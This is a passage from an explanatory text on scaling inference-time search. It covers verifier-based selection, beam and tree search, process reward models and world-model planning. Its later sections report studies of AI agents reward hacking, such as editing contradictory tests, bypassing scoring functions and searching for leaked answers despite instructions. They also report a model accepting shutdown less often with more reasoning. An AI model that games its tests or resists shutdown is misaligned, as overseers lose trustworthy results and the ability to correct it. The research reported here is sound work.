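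Choosing the highest-scoring answer is sometimes more reliable than choosing at random among answers that pass. Iyengar used a language-model verifier to choose among up to 16 patches for each SWE-bench Verified issue. With two or more patches, the top-scoring patch did better than a random choice among those above a threshold, at every threshold tested. On MATH-500, a subset of MATH, choosing by a score that combines many weaker verifiers reached 86 to 93%, against about 81% for a random choice among answers that language-model judges accepted. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the same combined score reached about 43%, while a single judge call per answer reached 46 to 49%. The MATH-500 and GPQA comparisons don't isolate the selection rule, because the judges and the combined score are different verifiers, but they do show that whether a scorer is the better choice can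 depend on the benchmark.

### Wrong answers that fool most judges

Majority voting needs no verifier because it returns the most common final answer. With enough samples, its accuracy settles at the share of problems where the most common answer is correct. Iyengar finds that in Brown and colleagues' samples from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, majority voting stayed near 43% on MATH while coverage reached 98%. So on more than half the problems, the model could produce the right answer but produced some wrong answer more often.

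Using several judges fails as a remedy if they make the same mistakes. Iyengar examined how eight language-model judges assessed answers by Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Of the 11,015 wrong answers on MATH-500, a third were accepted by at least six judges. If each judge had independently accepted half of the wrong answers, only about one in seven would have been accepted by six or more.

Iyengar then compared one call to a randomly chosen judge with a majority vote over nine such calls. More calls raise the ceiling on success only if they increase the ratio of the true to the false acceptance rate. On MATH-500, the true acceptance rate rose from 93.1% to 95.5% and the false acceptance rate from 50.7% to 53.4%, so the ratio fell from 1.84 to 1.79. Nine calls lowered the ceiling on 61% of the problems, and the eight extra calls per answer changed the measured success rate by no more than 0.3 points.

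On GPQA, voting worked much better. The false acceptance rate fell by a quarter while the true acceptance rate rose by 7%, and success improved by 1.2 points with four candidate answers and 4.8 points with 64. A majority vote strengthens the view most judges already hold about an answer, so it helps where most judges reject the typical wrong answer.

### When wrong answers have a cost

A wrong program is often worse than no program, because a bug that passes the tests may reach customers. The discussion so far has treated the two as equal. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured how much counting this harm changes the value of repeated attempts in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*.

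The researchers used two sets of short programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP, whose original tests miss many errors. They used the original tests as the verifier and the much larger test suites of HumanEval+ and MBPP+ to judge whether programs were actually correct. For each model, they generated at least 200 programs per task on HumanEval+ and 50 on MBPP+. They also read ten of the wrong programs that had passed the original tests. One was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list but also turned decimals into whole numbers, which the original tests missed because they contained only whole numbers. Another failed on an empty list, and a third was too slow on large inputs.

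The programs that passed the original tests were wrong more often when they came from weaker models. Resampling can't raise a model's accuracy above the share of its passing programs that are correct, so these errors limit what a weak model can achieve. Even with unlimited attempts, several models could not match GPT-4o's accuracy from a single attempt. Tasks with poor tests caused most of the effect.

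Iyengar's study of HumanEval+ measures the false acceptance rate, which is the share of wrong programs that pass, while Stroebl and colleagues measure the share of passing programs that are wrong. The false acceptance rate rose with the model's ability, from 1.5% for the weak model Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. This is compatible with a weak model having a larger share of wrong programs among those that pass. Suppose a weak model is right 10% of the time and 1.5% of its wrong programs pass, while a strong one is right 90% of the time and 31% of its wrong programs pass. About 12% of the weak model's passing programs are then wrong, compared with 3% of the strong one's. The strong model's mistakes are harder to catch, probably because many are near misses, but it makes far fewer of them.

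When a developer upgrades a model and keeps the same tests, the programs that pass will be more reliable overall, but the tests will catch a smaller share of the errors that remain.

To find the best limit on attempts, Stroebl and colleagues scored each correct program 1 and subtracted 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8 for each wrong program that passed the tests. A task on which nothing passed scored zero, and generating programs carried no penalty. When the penalty for a wrong program was 4, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models compared. It was often below ten at other penalties too. When the penalty was high enough, the best limit was zero, meaning a developer would do best not to use the model.

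This low limit comes from mixing easy and hard tasks. On a single task, if each wrong program costs c, the expected reward is

(1 − (1 − s)ᴺ) · (a − c·f(1 − p)) / s.

The sign of this expression doesn't depend on N, so more attempts always help if it is positive, and even one attempt is a mistake if it is negative. A developer who can't tell the tasks apart has to choose one N for all of them.

Suppose the model solves half of the tasks 50% of the time and the other half once in a thousand attempts. The tests accept all correct programs and 2% of wrong ones, and the reward is 1 for an accepted program that is correct and −4 for one that is wrong. The average reward per task is 0.19 with a limit of one attempt, peaks at 0.28 with a limit of three, falls to 0.09 with ten and is negative from 13 onwards. The early attempts solve nearly all the easy tasks, and after that almost every program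 that passes is a wrong answer to a hard task. A program that passes on the first attempt is correct 94% of the time, compared with 9% for one that first passes on the tenth, although both passed the same tests.

Stroebl and colleagues saw the same pattern in their data. Most tasks fell into two groups by difficulty, and the share of wrong programs rose with the number of attempts. It rose much more slowly for some models, including the Code Llama family, and the researchers could not explain why. Wrong programs that passed the tests tended to follow naming and commenting guidelines less closely than correct ones.

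The exact limits are specific to these tasks and models, which are now old. The tests were also unusually favourable in one respect, because people wrote them and the researchers assumed that they never rejected a correct program, which tests written by a model may do. But the reasoning applies to any verifier that sometimes accepts wrong answers, and a developer can apply it by being more suspicious of a pass that comes after many attempts than of an early one.

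### Proof checkers

Very hard problems need a very reliable verifier. Suppose a model finds a correct proof once in a million attempts. If the verifier accepts one in a thousand wrong proofs, only about one in a thousand passing proofs is correct. If it accepts one in a billion wrong proofs, 99.9% of passing proofs are correct. If it never accepts a wrong proof, the success formula becomes 1 − (1 − τp)ᴺ, which approaches 100% as N grows, so a developer can keep searching for as long as the budget allows.

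Proof checkers come close to this. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, a small program called the kernel checks every step of a proof. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the zeros of the zeta function, which are closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. He produced the proof using Claude, the company's AI model. It is 17 million lines of Lean, too many for anyone to check by reading. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

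Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, describes many of the checks. All 175,187 files compiled, the main theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms, and two independently written kernels accepted the whole proof. Separate kernels matter because a checker is software and can have bugs. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元, in *黎曼猜想迎来大结局！Lean官方认证：Claude证明无误* (2026), notes that Lean's official kernel once had a soundness flaw, which its developers fixed within four hours. A long search could in principle find such a flaw before it finds a real proof. To get past several kernels, a false proof would have to exploit a flaw in each of them, which is much less likely if the kernels were written independently. The eight judges on MATH-500 gave far less protection because the same wrong answers fooled most of them.

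A checker can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but people have to decide whether the statement means what mathematicians intend. For the Riemann proof, there was strong reason to trust the statement because *Mathlib*, Lean's shared library of mathematics, already contained a formal version of the hypothesis that experts in Lean and number theory had reviewed. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes this version. KIberblick's *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (2026) points out that, because it already existed, Alpöge could not have worded it to suit his proof. The Lean community also wrote the statement in a separate file that used only Mathlib, and two independent tools confirmed that it matched the theorem he had proved.

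The release also included theorems about Dirichlet L-functions, which are relatives of the zeta function, and supplied its own formal statements for them. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* goes through these statements clause by clause. In two of them, a strict inequality excludes zeros that the hypothesis is not meant to cover. Changing "greater than" to "greater than or equal to" would let those zeros in and make the statements false, so no sound checker would accept a proof. A clause that excludes too much is more dangerous, because it can leave a statement that is true but trivial, and a search would probably prove that statement long before it proved the real theorem.

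The programmer would face the same risk if she replaced her tests with a formal specification. A checker could then prove that her merging function meets the specification for every possible input, but if the specification only forbids duplicate customers in the merged database, a function that deletes every record also meets it.

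## Search that scores partial answers

Best-of-n and rejection sampling score only finished answers. If the first line of a long mathematical solution contains a mistake, the model still writes the rest. Search avoids some of this waste by scoring partial answers, but these are harder to score accurately, and search relies on the score many times instead of once.

In *beam search*, the base model writes several possible first steps, each of which can be a single word or a whole line of reasoning. A scorer rates each step, and the program keeps the few with the highest scores. The model then writes several continuations of each one kept, the scorer rates those, and the cycle repeats until the remaining answers are complete.

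*Tree search* keeps its branches and can return to them, unlike beam search, which never returns to a branch it has deleted. In Monte Carlo tree search, the program starts at the prompt and follows steps that have scored well or that it has rarely tried. It adds a new step, has the model finish the answer from there, and scores the result. It then updates the average score of every step on that path and repeats the process until its budget runs out.

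### Selection at every step

Suppose an answer has five steps, and at each step a program draws four continuations from the base model and keeps the best. The model writes 20 steps to produce one finished answer, the same number as in best-of-4.

| Method | Steps written | Finished answers | KL (nats) | Most that one answer's probability can grow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single sample | 5 | 1 | 0 | 1× |
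| Best-of-4 | 20 | 4 | 0.64 | 4× |
| Best of four at every step | 20 | 1 | 3.2 | 1,024× |
| Best-of-64 | 320 | 64 | 3.2 | 64× |

Each choice among four continuations adds 0.64 nats to the total divergence. Stepwise selection therefore applies about as much optimisation pressure as best-of-64 while generating a sixteenth as much text. Best-of-n would apply no pressure if it had only one finished answer to choose from.

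The last column matters for rare failures. Each choice can make a continuation up to four times as likely, so five choices can make an answer up to 4⁵, or 1,024, times as likely. An answer that the base model gives once in a million draws could therefore appear about once in a thousand searches.

With a perfect scorer, this extra pressure produces better answers. If each of five steps adds an independent, normally distributed amount of quality with a standard deviation of 1, picking the best of four at every step gains 5.1 points on average. Best-of-4 on whole answers gains only 2.3, because selecting a whole answer means keeping its weak steps along with its strong ones.

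If the scorer is imperfect, one mistake can rule out every correct answer. Suppose only one of the four first steps can lead to a correct answer. If the scorer rates another step higher, the program discards the workable one, and perfect scoring at the remaining steps can't bring it back. This mistake would not affect best-of-4, provided the scorer judged the finished answers correctly. If a scorer keeps a workable branch 90% of the time at each step, such a branch survives five steps 59% of the time and thirty steps only 4% of the time. Keeping more branches lowers this risk but uses more computation.

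### The model's own probability as the score

The scorer that needs the least extra computation is the probability that the model itself gives to the text. Machine translation systems relied on it for years, using beam search to look for the most probable translation. Widening the beam beyond a certain point made the translations worse. The survey *Neural Machine Translation* (2019) shows that the quality of one English–German system peaked at a beam of 10. With wider beams, the translations became too short.

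Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, built a search that always finds the most probable translation. It first ran beam search to get one complete translation, then explored the alternatives. Adding words can only make a partial translation less probable, so the search dropped any that was already less probable than the best complete translation so far. This was too slow for practical use, but it let them check what beam search had missed. They translated 2,169 English news sentences into German and measured quality with BLEU, which compares the wording with a human translation.

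| Search | BLEU | Missed the most probable translation | Empty translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable word each time | 29.3 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam of 10 | 30.3 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact | 2.1 | 0% | 51.8% |

For just over half the sentences, the model's most probable translation was empty. Beam search had produced good translations because it usually failed to find the most probable one. Even with a beam of 100, it failed to do so for 53.6% of sentences.

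An empty translation can be the most probable one because a translation's probability is the product of the probabilities of its words. A translation of twenty words with a probability of 60% each has a probability of about 1 in 27,000. If the model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of stopping immediately, the empty translation is more probable. Longer sentences have more probabilities to multiply, and the most probable translation was empty for nearly all sentences above 40 tokens.

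Stahlberg and Byrne list several explanations from earlier research. The model assigns probabilities one word at a time, which makes it hard to reserve the right amount for later words. Its probabilities may also be poorly calibrated, and noise in the training data may contribute. A more general statistical reason is that the most probable outcome can be very untypical. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, although almost no real sequence looks like that. Similarly, many acceptable translations of a sentence share the probability between them, so the one empty translation can be more probable than any of them.

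Requiring a minimum length did not solve the problem, because exact search then tended to return translations slightly longer than the minimum. Dividing the log-probability by the length worked much better. On about half the test sentences, it raised the BLEU score of exact search from 27.2 to 36.4, about the same as the 36.3 that a beam of 10 achieved under the same rule. Stronger search therefore no longer reduced translation quality once the score took length into account. Both results were still below the 37.0 that the narrow beam achieved with plain probability, which Stahlberg and Byrne take as evidence of a deeper flaw in the model. With a larger model, the empty translation scored highest for only 25.8% of sentences. These systems are long out of date, but they show unusually clearly how weak search can hide a bad objective.

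In *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026) applied the same kind of score to reasoning. They ran beam search with three small open models on 5,975 questions in mathematics, science, medicine and logic. They scored the steps either by the model's own confidence or with a *process reward model*, which is trained to rate individual steps of a solution. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when they widened the beam from one to four.

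| Model | Scored by own confidence | Scored by process reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | about 0 | +3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −5.4 | +6.2 |
| Mistral 7B | −3.9 | +8.9 |

The declines are uncertain, since Llama's result at width four had a standard error of 3.4 points. The contrast between the scorers is much clearer. Dalal and colleagues explain it with a model in which one candidate is correct and has an advantage of Δ, while every score contains normal noise with standard deviation σ. The best wrong candidate is expected to score as high as the correct one when the number of candidates reaches about

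n̂ = 1 + exp(Δ²/2σ²).

This is about 3 when Δ equals σ and 16 when Δ is 2.33σ, so a modest improvement in the scorer allows a much larger search. They interpret n̂ as the point beyond which search makes results worse, but their assumptions don't imply this, because independent noise never makes selection worse than a random draw. Accuracy can fall below that of a single sample only if the scorer's errors depend on quality, as they do when probability favours short translations.

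### Process reward models

Most work on process reward models concerns mathematics, where researchers can train them without human labels. They have a model complete a partial solution many times and use the share of completions that reach the correct answer as the training target.

In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained a scorer this way after finding that best-of-n easily exploited a scorer trained on human labels of another model's solutions. They used the new scorer to guide Google's PaLM 2 on 500 competition problems, with budgets of up to 256 sampled answers. Beam search did much better than best-of-n with small budgets, but its advantage shrank as the budget grew, and it often ended up doing worse.

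The average hid opposite trends on easy and harder problems. Snell and colleagues sorted the problems into five levels by how often the base model solved them. On the two easiest levels, beam search got worse as its budget rose from 4 to 256, while best-of-n did not. On the next two levels, beam search was consistently better. On the hardest level, nothing helped much. They suggest that on easy problems the scorer is already mostly right, so extra search mainly amplifies its quirks. On harder ones, the base model rarely finds a correct solution without guidance. Some solutions found by search ended in repetitive steps with little content, and others were only one or two steps long, which is direct evidence that the search was exploiting the scorer.

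They also tried lookahead, in which the model writes up to three further steps before the scorer judges the current one. Lookahead generally did worse than the other methods at the same budget, even though it should give a better estimate. One possible reason is that the search exploited the scorer's errors. Another is that three steps of lookahead quadruple the computation per candidate, so the same budget covers only a quarter as many. With a budget of 16, choosing the method according to each problem's difficulty nearly matched best-of-64, not counting the computation needed to estimate that difficulty.

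Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing the Broken Compass*, found a similar pattern with newer models. On the easiest problems in MATH, majority voting with Qwen2.5 3B was right 93% of the time, compared with 79% when a process reward model chose the answer. On the hardest problems, the reward model did better, with 46% right compared with 37% for majority voting.

As Li and colleagues drew more samples, the reward model's top choice more often changed from a correct answer to a new, incorrect one. Accuracy levelled off at around 30 samples, while coverage kept rising. The highest-scoring wrong answers usually appeared fewer than five times among the samples. Li and colleagues think reward models score such answers inaccurately because their training data contained few like them. Part of the pattern may just reflect how many different wrong answers a large sample contains. Any imperfect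 scorer would also be expected to switch to wrong answers more often as the number of candidates grows. Since accuracy did not fall, switches from wrong answers to correct ones must have roughly balanced these.

Monte Carlo tree search worked best with about five branches at each point and a depth of three to five steps, and wider or deeper trees did worse. Li and colleagues got better results by adding up the scores of all solutions that reached the same final answer, so that one inflated score counted for less. They also had the model write complete solutions from promising openings instead of branching at every step. With Llama 3.1 8B, this solved 67% of the MATH problems, compared with 62% for best-of-n and 57% for tree search.

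Early steps seem to be the hardest to score. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) measured how well a process reward model's scores predicted whether the final answer would be correct. The correlation was about 0.5 near the end of a solution and 0.37 ten steps earlier. Across 23 sets of problems, best-of-8 averaged 72.7%, beam search up to 71.9% and Monte Carlo tree search 71.2%, although the searches generated far more text. A method that always extended the highest-scoring partial solution, however short, scored only 46%. The paper tested one language model with one scorer, so other pairs may do better.

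Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, looked for where searches went wrong. At each step, they had the model complete each partial solution several times to see which could still reach the right answer. Between 77% and 89% of failed searches had at least one workable partial solution at some point but discarded every such solution.

Search guided by a learned scorer had much higher coverage than plain sampling when each produced one finished answer per problem. On MATH, plain sampling overtook it at four answers and led by about 20 percentage points at 32, with the largest gaps on the harder problems. This does not necessarily conflict with the PaLM 2 experiments, where beam search helped on hard problems, because those experiments measured whether the final answer was correct, not coverage.

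### How small errors build up

Small scoring errors can add up to a large one over a long answer. Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, give an example with strings of the letters a, b and c, in which a string is good if it contains no c. The ideal sampler would choose a and b equally often. If the scorer overrates every partial string ending in a by 10%, a program that picks letters in proportion to their scores will choose a 52.4% of the time. This is barely noticeable in 100 letters. In 10,000 letters, the program produces about 5,238 a's where the ideal sampler would produce 5,000, give or take 50, so the two samplers give almost entirely different strings. All the strings are still good, but the program has lost most of the variety it was supposed to preserve.

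In another of their examples, the score reflects each choice one step late. This doesn't help a program that only moves forward, because it can't go back and change the choice, but a program that can delete steps could still use the score.

Their algorithm, VGB, does this by moving at random through the tree of partial answers. Half the time it stays where it is, and otherwise it adds a step or deletes the last one. The weight on each new step is its probability under the base model multiplied by its estimated value, and the weight on deleting the last step is the estimated value of the current partial answer. If that value is 0.4 and the possible continuations average 0.1, then when the algorithm moves, it goes back with probability 0.4/(0.4 + 0.1), or 80%. The algorithm is therefore more likely to add an overrated step, but the same overestimate makes it more likely to delete that step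 later, so the error cancels out in the long run.

Rohatgi and colleagues prove that, with backtracking, finished answers of any length follow the intended distribution if the scores of partial answers are within a fixed factor of the truth and the scores of finished answers are exact. The computation required grows with the cube of the length, or the square with a known refinement. Without exact final scores, they prove only that typical good answers don't become too rare. So backtracking can correct for misleading scores of partial answers, but if the final score overrates some answers, the algorithm will return too many of them.

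The experiments used small models and simple tasks. In one, a model with half a billion parameters wrote test cases for a Python function. The lengths of the test cases were closer to the intended distribution with VGB than with the forward-only method, with an error of 70 compared with 92. The types of object in the test cases were no closer, and the share of distinct test cases was about the same. In most of the tasks, the gains required more computation.

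### Planning with a learned model of the world

A robot that plans its movements has to predict their effects. It can learn a *world model*, which predicts what comes next from the current situation and a proposed action. Search then relies on both the predictions and the scores of the predicted outcomes being right.

Tian, Wen and Li (2026) measured what happens when such a planner searches for longer in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*. In their Wall task, an agent must go through a door to get from one room to another. The planner draws 300 sequences of actions, keeps the 30 that the world model predicts will end closest to the goal, and draws the next 300 from a distribution fitted to those 30. The researchers carried out the resulting plan after every round, on 148 problems.

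The success rate peaked at 56% after 11 rounds of search, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, even though the predicted distance from the goal kept shrinking. The final plan after 30 rounds failed on 52% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. The plans all covered the same number of actions, so the decline came from searching longer, not from planning further ahead.

The failures came from an error in the training data. The images showed the agent moving two units for each unit of action, but the stored positions recorded only one. The model had learned to underestimate how far actions moved the agent, and the planner exploited this by choosing actions that were too large. Retraining on corrected positions raised the success rate after 30 rounds to 82%. Limiting actions to the range seen in training raised it only to 52%, because the planner could still combine ordinary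 actions into sequences that the model mispredicted.

In seven of the thirteen combinations of model, task and planner that Tian and colleagues tested, the final plan failed to solve between 14% and 68% of the problems solved earlier. In the other six, it failed to solve at most 8%, and in two of those it solved them all. Replanning after carrying out the first plan also helped, since the agent could then recover from a bad plan.

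Planning further ahead adds another problem. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) explains that a planner tends to push the model into situations that were rare in its training data, and that even small errors accumulate as the model predicts each new state from its own previous prediction.

Chess programs also search through possible future moves, and looking further ahead generally makes them stronger. A program applies the rules exactly, so the positions it calculates are the ones those moves would produce, however many moves ahead it looks. It also identifies checkmate exactly. It relies on estimates only where the search stops before the end of the game. Errors in those estimates can still affect which move it chooses, but a deeper search often finds the reply that refutes an overrated move.

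Language-model search has one of these advantages. The result of adding a step to a solution is known exactly, so prediction errors don't accumulate. But the final score usually comes from a learned model, so looking ahead often replaces one estimate with another. In mathematics, a proof checker can give an exact result at the end. A poor step scorer may still lead the search to discard the branch that contains the proof, but the checker will reject false proofs.

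## Longer reasoning and repeated attempts by AI agents

In the searches described so far, a program outside the model decided which answers to keep. An *AI agent* can do much of this itself. It consists of a language model and software that carries out the model's actions, such as running a command or editing a file. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) describes the loop behind coding agents. The model reads the task and the record so far, then writes a response. If the response contains a command, the software runs it, adds the output to the record and calls the model again. The run ends when the model responds without a command.

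Suppose the programmer gives her database task to such an agent instead of sampling a thousand programs. The agent writes a version, runs her tests, reads which ones failed, changes the code and tries again. It may make fifty attempts, and she sees only the last. The agent selects among approaches using the test results and also its own judgement, for example when it drops an approach before testing it. A *reasoning model*, which writes out its working before it answers, can search this way without tools, by considering several approaches in its working and abandoning most of them.

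### Attempts that depend on each other

Best-of-n draws its candidates independently, so a flaw that occurs once in a million answers is just as rare in the thousandth candidate as in the first. But an agent's later attempts depend on its earlier ones. After reading the error messages from twenty failures, the agent may be much more likely to produce a correct solution on its next attempt, and also much more likely to try to get around the tests. The np bound on rare outputs and the KL formula for best-of-n both assume independent draws, so neither applies to an agent's run.

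In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) show that memory can greatly affect a model's use of shortcuts. They planted shortcuts in text-based games so that software could record exactly when a model used one. In one experiment, three models each played 20 series of ten Wordle games and remembered the earlier games in each series. The models often played several games before first using the shortcut, then almost always used it again. Two other models never used it in this set-up.

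Suppose a model has a 5% chance of discovering a shortcut in each game and uses it whenever it knows it. Without memory of earlier games, it would use the shortcut in 5% of games. With memory, the chance that it uses the shortcut in game k is 1 − 0.95ᵏ, which reaches 40% by the tenth game and averages 24% over the ten games.

An agent also often works on the same computer as the tests that score it, with permission to read and edit files, so it may be able to study the tests, alter them or look for an existing answer. A base model can't do any of this while writing a candidate for best-of-n.

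### How often agents game their tests

In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), the AI evaluation organisation METR tested an early version of OpenAI's o3 on two sets of software and AI research tasks, HCAST and RE-Bench. The model reward hacked in 0.7% of HCAST runs and about 30% of RE-Bench runs, including every run of one RE-Bench task. The RE-Bench tasks let the model see the entire scoring function, which may have made the function easier to bypass and drawn attention to that option. These tasks may also have been harder, and METR ran the agent on them with different software, so the comparison doesn't isolate one cause.

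METR identified suspicious runs by their unusually high scores or by having another model flag them, then reviewed them by hand. When it compared the two methods on runs from a model other than o3, each missed cases that the other caught. The true rates for o3 may therefore be higher.

Misunderstanding the task explains only some of these cases. After one such plan, METR asked o3 ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. On some other tasks it reliably answered "yes". METR also tried telling o3 not to cheat on one task, with 20 runs for each wording, and its behaviour barely changed.

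*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids the need for manual review by making honest success impossible. The researchers changed the tests in existing coding tasks to contradict the written specification. If the specification implies that an input of 2 should give 4, a changed test might require 5. A program that follows the specification then fails, so any pass violates the specification. The researchers told the agents to follow the specification, leave the tests alone and stop if they found a flawed one, so an ideal agent would score zero.

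GPT-5 was tested on two altered versions of 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. It passed 76% of the tasks when one test required a wrong value, and 54% when two tests contradicted each other. On a set of short programming puzzles with one wrong value, it passed only 2.9%.

These rates measure how often the models disobeyed instructions more reliably than how often they were deceitful. The tests were wrong, and the Claude models usually passed by editing them. They may have been trying to correct the tests, even though they had been told not to. In another case, Claude Opus 4.1 described the behaviour that the faulty test required as a way to stay compatible with older code, and Zhong and colleagues could not tell whether this was an excuse or a misunderstanding.

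The cheating rates also depended heavily on the set-up. With looser instructions, GPT-5's rate rose from 54% to 66%. When the researchers let it end the run and ask for human help, the rate fell to 9%. The same option cut o3's rate from 49% to 12% but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero but worsened performance on the original tasks. On the short puzzles with contradictory tests, just changing the wording of the instructions cut GPT-5's rate from 92% to 1%. METR's finding that instructions hardly matter is therefore specific to its model and task.

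Newer models still take shortcuts. Roth and colleagues tested 12 models on four kinds of planted shortcut, in series of three games. The average share of series in which a model used at least one shortcut ranged from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast. Rates also differed greatly between shortcuts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 read a hidden solution in 1.8% of series but exploited a bug in the game in 36%, so a model's behaviour on one kind of test is a poor guide to its behaviour on another.

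Gui gave recent coding models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3, 20 hard tasks from three large open-source projects. He had removed the answers from the environment and cut off network access. Nearly every model still searched for an existing answer on some tasks, usually after an honest attempt had stalled. Gui believes the models learned to do this in training environments where answers had leaked. That would explain why they searched for answers that weren't there, but the experiment did not examine their training.

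In 2026, METR also studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI (*Progress Report*, 2026). According to Futurism's *Rogue's Gallery*, an Anthropic agent in that study exploited a loophole even though its instructions had ruled out cheating and workarounds. A single run can't show how often this happens, but it shows that the problem still occurred a year after the o3 tests.

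### Whether more effort raises the rate

Researchers must give the same model different budgets to test whether a longer search causes more reward hacking. Zhong and colleagues compared runs that allowed one submission with runs that allowed several, with feedback on failed tests. On average across the models, the extra submissions raised the pass rate on the original tasks from 80% to 83%, and the cheating rate on tasks with contradictory tests from 33% to 38%. The increase in cheating is larger, but it applies only to tasks whose tests are impossible to pass honestly. If 5% of a developer's tasks had such tests, extra submissions would raise the rate of legitimate passes across all tasks by about 2.9 percentage points and the rate of cheating by 0.25 points.

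*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger effect when agents optimised 43 small programs for graphics processors. The agents could see how fast each program ran by itself, and a held-out measurement tested whether it sped up the training of a whole AI model. The share of tasks on which only the visible score improved rose from 26.4% after 10 steps of search to 57.8% after 100.

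Zhao and colleagues count all of these cases as reward hacking, but some may be honest work, since speeding up one component often does little for the whole. The share can also rise because longer searches find visible gains on tasks that previously had none, so the result doesn't show that real performance fell. It does show that a developer relying on the visible score would be misled on more tasks after a longer search.

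In the main SpecBench experiment, agents wrote 30 whole systems, such as databases and compilers. The visible tests checked features one at a time, and the held-out tests combined them. More search steps did not reliably close the gap between the two scores, and for two of the three agents it widened late in the search. In one run, an agent wrote a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The search program, which was external to the agent and compared only visible scores, selected another of the agent's versions as the final answer. That version passed 97% of the visible tests but none of the held-out ones because it wasn't a working compiler.

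Having agents review their own work did not reliably reduce reward hacking. Zhao and colleagues had agents check for signs of it whenever the visible score improved. This lowered the rate of reward hacking by about 19 percentage points on the graphics programs but raised it by about 21 points on a set of ten algorithm problems. With so few problems, the increase may partly be noise.

More reasoning could reduce reward hacking by giving a model time to reconsider cheating, or increase it by giving the model time to work out how to cheat. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) tested this in eight settings, five of which did not involve coding. In one, the model works in sales and can meet its quota only by recording an invalid sale.

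All six models in the comparison gamed their tasks more often at high reasoning effort than at low effort, although the error bars overlapped for three of them. The Claude models and Gemini 2.5 Pro had a budget of 16,000 tokens at high effort and 2,480 at low effort. If effort made no difference and the models were independent, the probability of an increase in all six would be 1 in 64. This is fairly good evidence that higher effort increases gaming on average, but the size of the increase is uncertain.

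More reasoning also helped in some cases that the average does not show, as every model gamed at least one setting less often at high effort. With more reasoning, the two Claude models recorded fewer invalid sales, while o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recorded more. Both Claude models also had their highest or joint-highest overall rate of gaming with no reasoning. For them, a little reasoning generally did no harm and may have helped them follow the user's intention, but a larger budget removed some or all of any benefit.

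Training made a clearer difference than effort. In four pairs of open models, the version trained with reinforcement learning for reasoning gamed its tasks 32% to 170% more often than the version without that training.

Difficulty may explain why extra attempts matter more on some tasks than on others. Roth and colleagues found that most models used shortcuts more often as the games became harder, such as when Wordle allowed fewer guesses. Gui saw the same pattern in coding. But Zhong and colleagues found that agents cheated more on impossible versions of easy tasks than of hard ones.

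These results are compatible because honest effort fails on every impossible task, whether the original was easy or hard. The work needed to cheat varies, and in a complicated codebase even cheating takes a good understanding of the code. On ordinary tasks, difficulty determines whether honest attempts succeed. As with resampling, a larger budget goes mostly to the problems that earlier attempts failed to solve.

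### When longer reasoning lowers accuracy

Longer reasoning can also make answers worse when there is no test to exploit. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) built tasks to reveal such cases. In one, they told the model that it had, for example, an apple and an orange, added irrelevant mathematics and asked how many fruits it had, which was always two. As they raised the reasoning budget, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90%, while o3's stayed fairly stable. When the irrelevant material was code instead, o3 became more accurate with a larger budget.

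Another task was to predict students' grades from facts about their lives. Study hours were the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.73. With more reasoning, Claude Opus 4 relied less on study hours and more on sleep and stress, and its predictions got worse. This resembles over-optimisation with plausibility as the proxy, since a longer search finds more explanations that sound reasonable. Showing the models examples of students with their real grades largely corrected the error, presumably because they then had something better than plausibility to check against.

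Gema and colleagues also let the models choose how long to reason, then compared short and long answers to the same question. On logic puzzles, the longer answers were less accurate for most models, and this pattern was much more consistent than with fixed budgets. However, it is weaker evidence that long reasoning causes errors, because a model that is failing to solve a puzzle may write more as a result. The longest answers contained a lot of second-guessing, which fits either explanation. On standard arithmetic benchmarks, accuracy stayed high as reasoning got longer.

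The researchers also asked models multiple-choice questions about safety. With more reasoning, the share of answers in which Claude Sonnet 4 accepted being switched off fell from 60% to 47%. For o3 it rose from 72% to 76%, and for DeepSeek R1 it hardly changed. The researchers focused on the question about being switched off because its trends were clear, while most of the other safety questions showed flat or noisy results. The answers show what models write about being switched off, which may differ from what an agent would do.

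### Systematic and incoherent errors

An agent that fails after a long run may have consistently pursued the wrong objective, or it may have failed in a way that it would not repeat. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separate the two by giving a model the same task at least 30 times and splitting its error:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the part that remains in the model's average answer, and variance comes from differences between its answers. *Incoherence* is variance divided by total error. Some invented numbers show how it behaves:

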